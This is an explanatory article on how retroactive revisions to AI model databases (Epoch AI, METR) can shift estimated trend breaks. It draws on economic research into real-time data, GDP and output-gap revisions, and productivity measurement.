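# Data Vintages and Retroactive Revision in AI Trend Databases

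## What a data vintage is and how a revision moves a trend break

Several organisations keep databases of AI models. An entry usually holds a model's name, developer, release date and one or more numbers, such as its score on a set of tests or the amount of computation used to train it. Researchers plot these numbers against the release dates and fit a line to estimate how fast AI is improving and whether the pace has changed. Epoch AI, a research organisation that maintains such databases, used this method to conclude that the best score on its index of AI capabilities has grown almost twice as fast since April 2024 as it did before.

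Database staff also change the record of past years when they add a model a year after its release, correct a date, or run an old model through a new test. A chart downloaded today can therefore differ from the chart on the same web page a year ago, even for the models that appear in both. Statistical offices similarly revise figures such as national output, and economists have studied these revisions since the 1950s. Most of their vocabulary applies unchanged to AI data.

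### Two dates for every figure

On 1 February 2008 the US Bureau of Labor Statistics published its first figure for the change in employment in January 2008, and on 7 March it published another. The blog of FRED, the data service of the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis, uses these two figures to introduce its archive of old data. January 2008 is the *reference date*, the date the figures describe, and 1 February and 7 March are publication dates.

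Let y(t, v) be the value for reference date t as published at date v. In an AI database, t is the day a model came out and v is the day someone looks at the database. A *vintage* is the state of the whole dataset at date v. Croushore and Stark (2001), in *A real-time data set for macroeconomists*, used the term for the quarterly snapshots of US data, back to November 1965, that they reassembled from old publications.

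Croushore (2008), in *Frontiers of Real-Time Data Analysis*, lays such data out with reference dates as rows and vintages as columns. Here is a corner of his table, which gives US real output in billions of constant dollars:

| Reference date t | v = Nov 1965 | v = Feb 1966 | v = May 1966 | v = Feb 2008 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1965, 3rd quarter | 609.1 | 613.0 | 613.0 | 3,214.1 |
| 1965, 4th quarter | – | 621.7 | 624.4 | 3,291.8 |
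| 1966, 1st quarter | – | – | 633.8 | 3,372.3 |

Each column shows the data available on one day, and each row shows how one figure was revised. The first releases (609.1, 621.7 and 633.8) run down the diagonal. The values jump in the last column mostly because the base year for prices changed, so growth rates are a fairer comparison. Estimated output growth in the last quarter of 1965 was 1.4% in the February 1966 vintage, 1.9% in the May 1966 vintage and 2.4% in the 2008 vintage.

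*Latest-vintage data* means the rightmost column, which includes every correction to date. *Real-time data* means only the figures that were public at each past date. Later revisions can still change the latest figures. For example, growth in US consumer spending for the second quarter of 1973 was 0.8% on first release, −1.3% in July 1982 and −0.2% after a revision in December 2003.

The St. Louis archive stores vintages compactly by attaching a start date and an end date to each value. FRED's *Real-Time Periods* describes these dates as marking the span in which the information was known until it changed. Forecasters without such an archive often cut the sample at some past date but take the numbers from today's file. The review *Forecasting* (2020) calls this pseudo real time. In the table, it means reading the 2008 column down to 1966 and treating the result as if it were the 1966 column.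 For AI forecasting, *Time-Series Foundation Models That Understand Data Revisions* (Ahmed, 2026) proposes a model that separates the time of an observation from the time it became available, though Ahmed has not yet run it on real data.

### How an entry changes

Suppose an invented database with an entry for a model named Larch: released in May 2024, score 62.

In January 2026 the staff add Rowan, a model that a small laboratory released in February 2024. The row for Rowan's release date, which was blank in every earlier vintage, now holds a number. This is called a *late addition*, or *backfill*. The 23 months between release and entry are Rowan's *reporting lag*. Epoch AI aims to add the most prominent models to its database within days, but warns that others may take months.

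A year later Larch passes 5,000 citations, and the staff mark it as "notable". This *reclassification* leaves the score at 62, but a trend drawn through notable models gains a data point for 2024. The 5,000-citation threshold is one of Epoch AI's actual criteria for notability, along with training cost and number of users, and a model can reach it years after release.

Next the staff run Larch on a longer set of tasks, and its estimate changes from 62 to 64. This is a *re-estimation*, not the correction of a mistake. It causes problems when it covers only some models. METR (2026), an organisation that measures how long a task AI systems can complete, re-estimated 14 of its 33 models on a new task suite in January 2026. A line through all 33 would be a *stitched trend*, mixing old and new estimates, and part of its slope could come from the change of task suite.

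The staff first dated Larch's entry 15 May 2024 because they knew only the month. They later found the announcement and changed the date to 2 May. A *correction of a release date* moves the score to a different row without changing the score. The placeholder again follows Epoch AI's practice of entering the 15th when the day is unknown and 1 July when the month is unknown too. Release dates change even for prominent models. The March 2025 version of Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro is dated 9 April 2025 in one Epoch table and 31 March 2025 in a later one.

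Then someone notices that the grading script counted blank answers as correct, and Larch drops from 64 to 59. This revision is the *correction of an error*. Such a correction can affect some models more than others. When METR (2026) fixed a mistake in its statistical model, the results for recent models fell by up to 20% and the results for earlier models fell by less.

Finally, a *change of definition* affects a whole column at once. The database used to label a model "frontier" if it ranked in the top ten by training computation at release, and the staff cut this to the top five. Epoch AI's documentation currently contains both versions, with top ten in the overview of *Data on AI Models* (2025) and top five in the guide to the data fields. Economic series have such changes too. In Croushore and Stark's archive, "real output" means gross national product up to the end of 1991 and gross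 domestic product from February 1992. The two differ persistently in one direction, so the effect of the switch does not average out like a random error.

Economists also sort revisions by cause, into *news* (information that nobody had at first) and *noise* (a measurement error in the first figure). This distinction matters most for long official series.

### The hinge fit

To date a change of pace, analysts commonly fit two straight lines that meet at a point:

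y = a + s1·min(t − b, 0) + s2·max(t − b, 0)

In this equation, t is the date and b is the *break date*. y rises at s1 a year before b, when the last term is zero, and at s2 a year after b, when the middle term is zero. At b both terms are zero, so y equals a and the lines join. Hansen (2015) studies this model in *Regression Kink With an Unknown Threshold*. Statisticians also call it the broken stick or segmented regression.

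For any fixed b, ordinary least squares gives a, s1 and s2. No such formula gives b, so the usual method is to try many values and keep the one with the smallest sum of squared errors. The candidates must lie inside the sample, since otherwise one of the lines would have no data to fit.

Take scores of 0, 1, 2, 3, 5 and 7 in years 0 to 5. Growth is one point a year up to year 3 and two points afterwards. Now suppose that re-scoring lifts the last three results by one point each, which gives 0, 1, 2, 4, 6, 8. The totals of squared errors are:

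| Candidate break | Scores 0, 1, 2, 3, 5, 7 | Scores 0, 1, 2, 4, 6, 8 |
|---|---|---|
| Year 1 | 0.70 | 0.40 |
| Year 2 | 0.32 | 0 |
| Year 3 | 0 | 0.32 |
| Year 4 | 0.40 | 0.70 |

The best break moves from year 3 to year 2. The slopes stay at 1 and 2, so a reader who checked only the growth rates would see no change.

There is a simple rule behind this. If every score from the break onwards rises by d points, the two lines cross d / (s2 − s1) years earlier. In the example that is 1 / (2 − 1), one year. The smaller the change of pace, the further a given revision moves its date. Epoch AI's slopes are 8.3 points a year before the break and 15.5 after it, so a one-point lift to all later scores would pull its date back by roughly a seventh of a year, or seven weeks. (The rule is exact only where the points lie on the lines and none falls between the old crossing and the new.)

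A search for the break point b always returns some best value, even when the data have no break. Ordinary significance tests do not apply here, because b has no meaning if there is no break. Hansen instead simulated how much a kink would improve on a single straight line by chance alone. In his example, US economic growth against government debt, the best fit has a kink at a debt of about 44% of GDP, but the p-value was 0.15, too high to reject the straight line.

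Epoch AI tested 5,000 candidate dates for a trend break and found that 8 April 2024 fit best. The resulting two-segment trend did better than a single line on two standard measures that penalise extra parameters. Across 2,000 resampled datasets, it did better on one measure 90% of the time and on the other, stricter one about 80% of the time. This is decent evidence for a break but much weaker evidence for the month, because the 90% range for the date runs from 17 March 2023 to 19 August 2024. The resampling draws different AI models each time but keeps their scores fixed, so the range doesn't account for any later re-scoring of the whole index.

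### Why record models make a trend fragile

Most AI trends include only *record models*, those that scored higher than every earlier model. This is reasonable for questions about the frontier, because a small, cheap model released last week is little evidence of the best that laboratories can do. But it leaves few data points. Epoch AI's fit started with 149 models and ended with 17.

GPT-4 (March 2023) is the only one of these records between GPT-3.5 (March 2022) and Claude 3 Opus (February 2024). Its score is 125.80, with an uncertainty range from 114.60 to 132.66. If a revision raised that score by 1.5 points, well within the range, Claude 3 Opus (126.57) and the April 2024 version of GPT-4 Turbo (127.25) would no longer be records, even though their own entries had not changed. Both models came out within six weeks of the estimated break.

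Adding a missing release date can also create a record. Epoch AI's table lists Claude Instant at 121.45 with no release date. It would become an eighteenth record if its date fell between the releases of GPT-3.5 (118.62) and GPT-4, but a date after GPT-4 would not change the trend.

In the toy series, a single late addition can turn an acceleration into a slowdown. Suppose someone discovers a forgotten model from year 1 with a score of 3. The old entries for years 1, 2 and 3 scored 1, 2 and 3. None of them exceeds 3, so all three drop out. The records are now 0, 3, 5 and 7, in years 0, 1, 4 and 5. Of the whole-year candidates, the best break is now year 1, with growth of about 2.8 points a year before it and 0.9 after. Four points are far too few to support either conclusion, but a frontier series with one record a year is not much better.

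Records are also biased upward, because a model is more likely to set one when its score happens to be too high than when it is too low. Careful re-testing should therefore lower records more often than it raises them.

### New points, revised points, new methods

An organisation may move its break date because new models have come out, old entries have changed, or the analysts now fit the line differently. Only new models reflect anything that has happened in AI since the earlier estimate.

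New models matter because a recent break is hard to date. At year 4 of the original toy series, an analyst has the values 0, 1, 2, 3 and 5. A break at any point from year 3 up to just before year 4 fits these perfectly, and the later the break, the steeper the second line. The analyst can date the break to year 3 only after seeing the value of 7 in year 5. This wait is an example of *detection delay*, the time between a real break and the signal of it. A *false alarm* is a signal of a break that did not happen. Measuring either for a monitoring rule requires replaying the rule on old vintages.

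Method changes range from trivial to large. Epoch AI originally fitted its second line and then shifted it to meet the first. When it fitted both together, at a reader's suggestion, the estimated break moved from 9 April to 8 April 2024. In another analysis it split the same index at the first "reasoning" models, which work through a problem at length before answering. This put the change in September 2024, with a rate of 14 points a year since then against 6 for non-reasoning models. The scores had been revised between the two analyses, so not all of the difference is due to method. A third Epoch AI analysis fits eight different curves. One version draws a sloping line between successive records instead of holding the last record flat, so that more frequent releases do not look like faster progress. Epoch AI also concedes that a single break is a simplification and that real accelerations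 may be more gradual, in which case there is no true date for the estimates to converge on.

Anyone who kept a copy of the old vintage can separate the reasons a trend break's date moved by refitting in stages. The starting point is the old method fitted to the old vintage. The first step refits it to the new vintage, leaving out every model released since the old vintage, so any change in the date comes from revision of the past, including late additions. The second step adds the newer models, and the third switches to the new method. The three changes add up to the total, though the share of each depends somewhat on the order of the steps. Without the old vintage, the first step is impossible, and the effect of revisions cannot be separated from the effect of newer models.

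## US output figures and the output gap: how far first estimates were revised

In October 1999 the US government revised its figures for real gross domestic product (GDP), the country's total output adjusted for price changes. The new figures showed somewhat faster growth over the previous decade than earlier reports had. Croushore and Stark use the episode to introduce the problems that revisions cause for forecasting and for judging past policy in *A Funny Thing Happened on the Way to the Data Bank*.

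Croushore and Stark trace the research on revisions to studies by Arnold Zellner (1958), Oskar Morgenstern (1963) and Rosanne Cole (1969). Early findings differed on how much revisions matter. Denton and Kuiper found in 1965 that preliminary figures led to large forecast errors, while Trivellato and Rettore found much smaller effects in 1986. The research was difficult partly because each researcher had to collect the old figures from scratch.

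### The release schedule

The Bureau of Economic Analysis (BEA), which compiles the US national accounts, publishes several estimates of each quarter's output because the source data arrive in stages. *News or Noise?* (Mankiw and Shapiro, 1986) describes the process in 1975–82, when the headline measure was gross national product (GNP). About 15 days after a quarter ended, BEA had all three months of data only for consumer spending on goods and for business purchases of cars and trucks. For most of investment, government spending and trade, it had two months of data and projected the third.

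The table gives the schedule with two measures for real GNP growth, both in percentage points at annual rates. The first is how much each estimate of growth varied from quarter to quarter. The second is the standard deviation of the revision still to come.

| Estimate | Timing | Variation in growth | Revision still to come |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flash | 15 days before the quarter ends | 3.8 | 2.2 |
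| Preliminary | 15 days after | 4.0 | 2.2 |
| First revision | 45 days after | 4.2 | 1.8 |
| Second revision | 75 days after | 4.1 | 1.8 |
| Final | February 1985 | 4.6 | – |

Each July BEA also revised the preceding three years, using sources such as tax returns and annual surveys of trade and manufacturing. About every five years it made a benchmark revision, which added data from the large censuses and sometimes new definitions. BEA still works in roughly this way, though the three quarterly estimates are now called advance, second and third, and economists usually call benchmark revisions comprehensive revisions.

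The revisions' standard deviation of 2.2 points is large for a series that grew by about 2.4% a year. Mankiw and Shapiro calculate that if the preliminary estimate showed no growth, a reader could be only 80% confident that the final figure would lie between −2.8% and +2.8%. *The Nature of GNP Revisions*, a Cleveland Fed working paper, reports an average absolute revision of 1.6 points from the 15-day to the final estimate over 1974–84.

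Most of the revision came after the 75-day estimate. The standard deviation of the revision was 0.9 points between the preliminary and 75-day estimates, and 1.8 points between the 75-day and final estimates. Someone who saw three similar figures in three successive months could easily have concluded, wrongly, that the number had settled.

### Two archives of old figures

Croushore and Stark began collecting vintages at the Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia in 1991. Undergraduate interns did most of the work of typing figures from old publications into spreadsheets. The publications often did not give the date a revision became public, which mattered because a figure released in the third week of February could not go into a snapshot dated 15 February. To catch errors, Croushore and Stark checked that the components of output added up to the total and plotted growth rates to look for implausible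 jumps.

Each vintage in the Philadelphia Fed's *Real-Time Data Set for Macroeconomists* holds the data as they stood on the 15th day of the middle month of a quarter. The August 1968 vintage, for example, contains quarterly series from the start of 1947 to the second quarter of 1968. The variables include output and its components, corporate profits, money supply, unemployment, consumer prices and interest rates. Users can now download every vintage of a variable or only its first, second and third releases.

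ALFRED, the St. Louis Fed's archive, returns the values of a series that were current on any past day a researcher chooses. It suits questions about a particular day, such as what a committee could have known on the morning it met, while the Philadelphia set is convenient for a test that repeats once a quarter.

Estimates of business investment growth in the five years to the end of 1979 were revised repeatedly. The November 1980 vintage gives growth of 3.9% a year, while the vintages of 1985, 1991, 1995 and 1999 give 5.8%, 5.2%, 5.7% and 6.5%. The estimate rose by almost a percentage point between the last two vintages, up to twenty years after the period ended. For the five years to the end of 1994, the estimate fell from 5.7% in the 1995 vintage to 2.7% in the 1999 vintage.

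Much of the second change came from a new method. Statisticians weight quantities by prices to add up different goods, such as computers and lorries. Until 1996 BEA used the prices of one base year for the whole series. This gave too much or too little weight to goods whose relative prices had since changed, a problem called substitution bias. Whenever BEA moved the base year, growth rates changed as far back as 1947. In 1996 it switched to chain weighting, which updates the weights every year. The switch mattered most for investment because computer prices had fallen so fast.

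Total output changed less between vintages, because errors in its components partly cancel. But the size of the slowdown after 1969 still depended on the vintage. In the 1975 vintage, output grew by 4.3% a year in 1964–69 and 2.1% in 1969–74, a drop of 2.2 percentage points. In the 1985 vintage, the two rates are 4.1% and 2.5%, a drop of 1.6 points. All six vintages that Croushore and Stark compare show a slowdown, so revision changed only its size.

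### Do published results survive?

If growth rates move this much, a published finding might depend on the month its author downloaded the data. Croushore and Stark (2002), in *Is Macroeconomic Research Robust to Alternative Data Sets?*, reran three well-known studies on several vintages.

The first, by Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott (1990), described which economic quantities rise and fall together over the business cycle. Its general pattern held up. For instance, the correlation between output and consumption was between 0.82 and 0.88 in every vintage tested.

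Robert Hall's 1978 finding about consumption did not hold up on revised data. Hall reasoned that people set their spending by their expected lifetime income, so once last quarter's consumption is known, earlier quarters should not help predict this quarter's. Croushore and Stark could reproduce his finding that they didn't help on the May 1977 vintage. On the February 1998 vintage, with the same quarters, the p-value fell to 0.02 and the hypothesis was rejected at the 5% level. It had survived every vintage before the switch to chain weighting. Croushore and Stark don't conclude that the newer data are right and Hall was wrong, since chain weighting might itself introduce patterns unrelated to his theory.

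The third study, by Olivier Blanchard and Danny Quah (1989), separated economic disturbances into supply shocks with lasting effects on output and demand shocks with temporary ones. The shapes of the responses were similar across vintages, but the response to a demand shock was sometimes five times as large with 1998 data as with 1988 data. One key coefficient fell from 4.62 with 1988 data to 2.45 with 1993 data and 0.63 with 1998 data. The revisions to the underlying series were not large, and Croushore and Stark suspect that they exposed an existing weakness in the estimation method. The method relied on a variable that, in the two earlier vintages, was almost uncorrelated with the one it was supposed to stand in for.

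They also argue that the latest vintage is not always the best. Because substitution bias grows with distance from the base year, a 1980s vintage might have been better for studying the 1970s than one from the early 1990s.

Forecasts can be less sensitive to revisions. In their 2001 article, Croushore and Stark predicted output growth over the next year from its own recent past, using first the figures available at the time and then the August 1999 figures. The typical error was 2.38 percentage points with the original figures and 2.40 with the later ones, probably because the forecasts were so poor that revisions hardly mattered by comparison. The errors differed a good deal in some periods, such as 1976. Stark and Croushore (2002), in *Forecasting with a Real-time Data Set for Macroeconomists*, warn that forecast errors can look deceptively low on latest-vintage data.

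### News or noise

Whether an early figure needs adjusting before use depends on why it gets revised. If BEA fills the gaps in its data with the best possible guess, the early estimate already reflects everything known at the time, and the revision is *news*. Nothing known earlier, including the estimate itself, should predict it. If the early estimate is instead the later figure plus a random measurement error, the revision removes *noise*. An unusually high early estimate is then probably too high and should be expected to be revised down.

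Each account corresponds to a regression:

- News: r − p = a + b·p + error. If revisions are news, a and b are both zero.
- Noise: r − p = a + b·r + error. If revisions are noise, b is zero.

Mankiw and Shapiro ran the first as a regression and tested the second with correlations, which give the same t-statistic as the regression slope. They also compared how much the successive estimates vary. A best guess varies less than the quantity it estimates, so variation should rise from one estimate to the next if the revisions are news, and fall if they are noise.

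Revisions to GNP growth for 1976–82 were much closer to news (information that arrived after the earlier estimate) than to noise (measurement error in that estimate). For GNP in current dollars, none of the correlations between a revision and the earlier estimates was statistically significant, while the correlations between revisions and later estimates were mostly between 0.4 and 0.6. Variation rose from 4.0 points in the flash estimate to 5.7 in the final one. Interest rates and stock returns did not help predict revisions either. The results for real GNP were similar but less decisive. One small revision, from the 45-day to the 75-day estimate, was predictable in that it tended to be positive.

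Mankiw, David Runkle and Shapiro had applied the same test to the money supply in 1984 and found the opposite, that first announcements behaved like noisy measurements. Mankiw and Shapiro suggest that the results differed because BEA staff met to evaluate and adjust their estimates before releasing them, whereas the Federal Reserve, which both measured and controlled the money supply, may have been reluctant to use judgment. An AI database that publishes raw test scores is probably more like the money supply case, because nobody lowers a surprisingly high score in light of other evidence.

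Mankiw and Shapiro acknowledge that seven years of data is a short sample, and they set definitional changes aside. When they started the sample in 1968, they got some rejections of the news hypothesis, which they tentatively attributed to imperfect corrections for old definitions. Croushore and Stark later applied the test to seven variables over 1965–95, with the definitional changes left in. They found that revisions during the first year were news for every variable, but later revisions were mixed. For real output, the revision between one year and three years had a correlation of −0.22 with the initial figure, which points to noise, and the revision after three years looked like news again. Only nominal output had revisions that were news throughout. Croushore and Stark could not find a statistical model that would predict the later revisions, and it's hard to see how one could, since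 each benchmark changes different things.

### Interest rates with the data of the day

The economist John Taylor proposed a rule in 1993 for the federal funds rate, the overnight interest rate that the Federal Reserve steers. It starts from the sum of inflation and a normal real interest rate of 2%. It then adds half of the amount by which inflation exceeds 2%, and half of the *output gap*, the percentage by which output is above or below its sustainable level. Collecting terms gives:

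interest rate = 1 + 1.5 × inflation + 0.5 × output gap

Taylor noted that the rule described actual policy from 1987 to 1992 surprisingly well, and many people took it as a benchmark for judging whether policy was too loose or too tight. But he had used figures published after the policy decisions had been made.

Orphanides (1997), in *Monetary Policy Rules Based on Real-Time Data*, recomputed it with what the Fed's staff believed at the time. (The American Economic Review published an article under this title in 2001.) He used the Greenbook, the forecasts that the staff prepare before each meeting of the Fed's policy committee and the Fed makes public five years later. For each quarter, he took the forecast from the meeting nearest the middle of the quarter.

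The average output gap over the six years was −1.25% in real time and −0.23% in the data of late 1994. Each one-point change in the gap changes the recommended interest rate by half a point, so the real-time recommendations were consistently lower. The difference between the two recommendations had a standard deviation of 0.58 percentage points and was almost 2 points at its largest. The difference between the rule and the actual interest rate had a standard deviation of 0.52 points with revised data and 0.68 with real-time data. Quarterly changes in the actual rate had a standard deviation of 0.54, so a forecaster who assumed no change would have predicted the rate better than the real-time rule.

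Some of this revision appeared within a year. Four quarters after a decision, revisions to the recommendation for that quarter had a standard deviation of 0.67 points and a maximum of 1.7 points.

In 1992 the interest rate was lower than the policy rule recommends when calculated from revised data. Observers attributed this to "financial headwinds", special weaknesses in the economy to which the Fed was responding. But when the rule is calculated from the figures available in 1992, the interest rate was above the recommended level all year, because the recovery looked worse at the time than it did later.

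When Orphanides estimated the Fed's behaviour from the data instead of assuming Taylor's numbers, he found a response to inflation close to 1.5 with revised figures, but one that could have been zero with real-time figures. He doubted that the Fed was ignoring inflation. When he used the staff's forecasts of inflation three or four quarters ahead, the response was again close to 1.5, which suggests that the committee was reacting to the inflation it expected. None of these estimates is precise, because the sample covered only 24 quarters.

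In *Monetary Policy Rules, Macroeconomic Stability and Inflation*, Orphanides (2001) extended the approach to 1966–95 and tested the claim that Fed policy changed after Paul Volcker became chairman in 1979. Studies using later data had concluded that the Fed responded weakly to expected inflation before Volcker, and that this explained the high inflation of the 1970s. Using real-time information, Orphanides found that policy was broadly similar before and after 1979, with a strong response to inflation forecasts in both periods.

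### The output gap

The output gap is measured against a trend, which makes its first estimates less reliable than those of output itself. Suppose output in an invented economy, measured as 100 times its logarithm, is 0, 2, 4, 6 and 6 in years 0 to 4. A straight line fitted to the five points reaches 6.8 in year 4, so the gap is −0.8 and the economy appears to be in a mild slump.

If output returns to its old path, with 10, 12 and 14 in the next three years, a line through all eight points gives a gap of −1.7 for year 4, a deeper slump. If output stays at 6 instead, the line flattens and the gap for year 4 becomes +1.1, a boom. In both cases the output figure for year 4 is still 6, and no other output figure has been revised.

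Orphanides and van Norden (2001), in *The Unreliability of Output Gap Estimates in Real Time*, a paper that the Review of Economics and Statistics published in 2002, measured how much of the problem comes from this and how much from revised data. They used Croushore and Stark's vintages and compared eight ways of estimating the trend in US output:

- Three methods treat the trend as a fixed function of time: a straight line, a quadratic curve, and a line with a break at the end of 1973.
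- The Hodrick–Prescott filter draws a smooth trend whose slope can drift.
- The Watson and Harvey–Clark models treat the trend and the cycle as unobserved processes and estimate both. Watson's has a constant average growth rate, and Harvey–Clark's lets the rate change.
- The Kuttner model adds inflation to Watson's, and the Gerlach–Smets model adds it to Harvey–Clark's, because inflation should contain information about the gap.

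For each method they computed the gap in several ways. The *Real-Time* series estimates each quarter's gap using only the vintage published then. The *Final* series applies the method once to the vintage of early 2000. The *Quasi-Real* series also uses the 2000 vintage but cuts it off at each quarter in turn, as in a pseudo-real-time test. The Real-Time and Quasi-Real estimates for a given quarter cover the same period and differ only in vintage, so the difference between them is the effect of revised data. The Quasi-Real and Final estimates use the same vintage, so the difference between them comes from later observations.

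The results below cover 1966–97 and are in percent of output. The "final gap" column shows the standard deviation of the Final series, and the revisions are root mean squares, which measure their typical size.

| Method | Final gap | Total revision | Part from revised data | Quarters with the wrong sign |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear trend | 3.87 | 5.12 | 1.44 | 49% |
| Quadratic trend | 2.72 | 2.91 | 1.06 | 35% |
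| Breaking trend | 2.58 | 1.78 | 1.10 | 22% |
| Hodrick–Prescott | 1.65 | 1.83 | 0.66 | 41% |
| Watson | 2.37 | 2.78 | 1.19 | 42% |
| Kuttner | 3.63 | 3.97 | 1.14 | 49% |
| Harvey–Clark | 2.17 | 1.82 | 0.66 | 34% |
| Gerlach–Smets | 1.95 | 2.17 | 2.05 | 41% |

For six of the eight methods, the typical revision was larger than the typical output gap. Real-time estimates from the linear trend and the Kuttner model had the wrong sign about half the time. The errors were also persistent, with a correlation of 0.80 to 0.96 between one quarter's revision and the next, so averaging over a few quarters would not have helped much. The Fed staff's estimates for the 1980s and early 1990s had revisions of similar size, so the problem was not limited to mechanical methods.

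Later observations had a larger effect than revised data for most methods. For the linear trend, the effects were 4.34 from later observations and 1.44 from revised data, and for the Hodrick–Prescott filter they were 1.60 and 0.66. The two effects don't add up to the total revision because they can offset each other. However, revised data accounted for nearly all of the linear trend's revision in late 1995, and for the Gerlach–Smets model the effect of revised data was almost as large as the total revision. That model's parameter estimates were very unstable, which may have magnified small changes in the data.

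For the last four models, Orphanides and van Norden split the effect of later observations again, using a fourth series called *Quasi-Final*. This series uses parameters estimated from the full sample but calculates each quarter's gap only from data up to that quarter. In the Watson and Kuttner models, most of the effect came from re-estimating the parameters. Both models assume constant long-run growth, but US growth was slowing, so each new estimate of the constant was lower than the one before. In the Harvey–Clark model, the parameters were fairly stable, and most of the effect came from using later data to estimate each quarter's gap.

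The breaking trend had the smallest total revision, but Orphanides and van Norden gave the method an advantage by specifying that a break had occurred at the end of 1973. They included the break from 1977 onwards, when they judged that economists could reasonably have accepted it. In practice, the break has to be found first. They report that their results were qualitatively similar when they left its date open.

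Adding inflation to the models didn't make them more reliable. The Kuttner model, which includes inflation, had larger revisions than the simpler Watson model because each extra parameter adds estimation error in a short sample.

Orphanides and van Norden conclude that real-time estimates of the output gap would remain unreliable even if the first output figures were more accurate. A series of AI scores has the same problem even if no score is ever revised, because confirming a recent break in the trend requires results from later models.

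The models' own error bars were not a dependable guide to the size of these revisions. In the Harvey–Clark and Gerlach–Smets models, the 95% range for the gap included zero in virtually every quarter from 1966 to 1997, which at least showed how uncertain the estimates were. The other two models understated the uncertainty. Watson's model implied a typical revision of 1.88 points, but the actual figure was 2.79. Kuttner's implied 1.32, and the actual figure was 3.98. The error bars allowed for uncertainty about each model's parameters, estimated from the full sample, but not for revised data or for the shorter samples available to analysts at the time.

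## Productivity and recession signals: breaks seen late, and signals that worked only in hindsight

Labour productivity is output per hour of work. In the United States it grew by 1.4% a year from 1974 to 1995 and by 2.8% a year from 1996 to 2005, according to The Washington Times (2007). This lasting change in a growth rate closely resembles a break in an AI trend. Few economists were sure of the change until the 2001 recession, when productivity kept rising even though the economy had stopped growing.

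*Productivity Measurement and Monetary Policymaking During the 1990s* (Anderson and Kliesen, 2005) traces the argument over productivity through successive data vintages and Federal Reserve policy committee transcripts. Output is the numerator of productivity, so every revision to output also changes productivity.

### What the figures showed at the time

During 1995 the President's Council of Economic Advisers projected productivity growth of 1.2% a year through 2002, slightly below the average since 1973. The first figures for 1995 suggested faster growth, but by mid-1996 revisions had cut that year's growth to less than 1%. Figures for 1996 published in 1996 and 1997 ranged from 0.5% to 1.5%. Anderson and Kliesen find no hint of an acceleration in the published data for these two years until the third quarter of 1997, and no clear support for one until mid-1998. In the 2005 vintage, growth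 in 1996 is much higher than in any of the early figures.

A careful analyst who looked for a break in early 1997 would therefore have found none. Forecasts of long-run productivity growth moved slowly at first and then quickly:

| When | Who | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|
| 1995 | Council of Economic Advisers, up to 2002 | 1.2% |
| January 1997 | Blue Chip survey of forecasters (implied) | about 1.4% |
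| 1997 | Congressional Budget Office, next ten years | 1.1% |
| 1999 | Robert Gordon, an economist sceptical of the acceleration | 1.85% |
| September 2000 | Blue Chip survey (implied) | about 2.7% |
| 2001 | Congressional Budget Office | 2.7% |
| 2001 | Council of Economic Advisers | 2.3% |
| 2003 | Robert Gordon | 2.5% |

Slow updating can be sensible when the data are noisy. Suppose a forecaster moves her estimate one eighth of the way toward the latest growth figure each year. If true growth jumps from 1.4% to 2.8% and stays there, her estimate is only about 2.0% after four years. Rules of this kind closely reproduce the long-run forecasts that economists made in the 1970s and 1990s. By September 2000, however, forecasters had probably overreacted to recent data. Anderson and Kliesen think the 2.7% forecast in the Blue Chip survey relied too heavily on the rapid growth of the preceding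 years.

Alan Greenspan, the Fed's chairman, challenged the official productivity figures without waiting for more data. Profits were strong, companies were ordering high-tech equipment and prices were hardly rising, which made little sense if productivity was stagnant. In February 1997 he told the committee that the only certain thing about the figures was that they were wrong.

He was right, but the transcripts show that similar reasoning had failed earlier. In 1983 Frank Morris, president of the Boston Fed, argued that the staff's estimate of trend growth was about a percentage point too low because companies had changed so much in the preceding three years. A staff economist recalled in 1992 that many people had overestimated the improvement in the early 1980s and that the decade had been disappointing. Both arguments relied on evidence from individual companies, and nobody could have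 told from the quality of the anecdotes which one was right.

### What the 1999 revision changed

In 1999 BEA began to count business purchases of software as investment, which counts directly toward total output. Previously it had treated software as an intermediate input, like a bakery's flour, whose value is counted only as part of the bread.

Counting software as output raises measured growth only if software grows faster than everything else. In an invented economy with 98 units of other output growing at 2% and 2 units of business software growing at 15%, growth is 2% without the software. With it, output rises from 100 to 102.26, so growth is 2.26%.

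The reclassification could create an acceleration only if it added more to growth after the break than before it. Gullickson and Harper, in a 2002 study that Anderson and Kliesen cite, estimated that industries outside manufacturing contributed 0.5 percentage points a year to growth in total factor productivity (the part of output growth that additional labour and capital do not explain) in 1990–95 and 0.6 points in 1995–99. Before the 1999 revision, the estimate had been zero. Software was only one reason for the change, but the comparison suggests that the revision raised growth by nearly the same amount before and after the break.

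Estimates for services changed most. Early data showed no acceleration there, and Gordon argued that productivity had not accelerated in almost 90% of the economy. In the 2005 vintage, trend growth in services more than doubles around 1995. Anderson and Kliesen repeat the economist Zvi Griliches's warning that the best-measured industries often have the largest early revisions, because better data arrive sooner. The figures for services looked stable because statisticians had filled the gaps by extrapolation.

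A change in data collection may also have exaggerated the role of semiconductors in the acceleration. Many economists attributed the acceleration to a faster fall in semiconductor prices, which seemed to begin in early 1997. In a 2001 presentation to a BEA advisory committee, Mike Holdway said the faster fall most likely reflected new price sources, catalogues and trade publications, that statisticians began using at that time. In models that infer productivity growth in chip-making directly from falling chip prices, the new sources alone would look like a technological speed-up.

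Later revisions erased part of the gain but did not remove the break of the 1990s. In 2001 BEA lowered measured output, and productivity growth over the previous three years fell by more than three-quarters of a percentage point. It cut growth for 2001 again in 2002. In 2005 it reduced output growth over the preceding three years by 0.3 points a year, and in 2007 it sharply lowered productivity growth for 2004–06.

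Individual years have been less stable. The first estimate of productivity growth in 1973, the year that usually marks the start of the earlier slowdown, was about 3%. Revisions lowered it sharply, then raised it from the late 1980s. In the 2005 vintage it was above the first estimate, so by that vintage growth did not slow in 1973. Goto, Jacobs and van Norden (2025) find that estimates for 2000 changed substantially in 2003 and again in 2009, and that neither change lasted.

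### How well can a break be dated?

An analyst who suspects a break on a known date can compare average growth before and after it. The standard test statistic for this exceeds 3.84 in 5% of cases where nothing has changed. If she searches for the date, as in the hinge fit, and keeps the largest statistic, the 5% threshold rises to about 8.7. This assumes she excludes break dates in the first and last 15% of the sample, as is common.

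That exclusion itself delays detection. In a sample from 1947 to 1999, 15% is almost eight years, so the test could not have placed a break in 1995. An analyst can exclude less, but the threshold then rises further.

*The New Econometrics of Structural Change* (Hansen, 2001) reviews these tests and the methods for estimating when a break occurred. Hansen applied them to monthly productivity in durable goods manufacturing, where the acceleration was especially strong. He found good evidence of a break sometime between 1992 and 1996, and weaker evidence of others in the 1960s and early 1980s. Even with more than fifty years of monthly data, the date of the 1990s break was uncertain by about four years.

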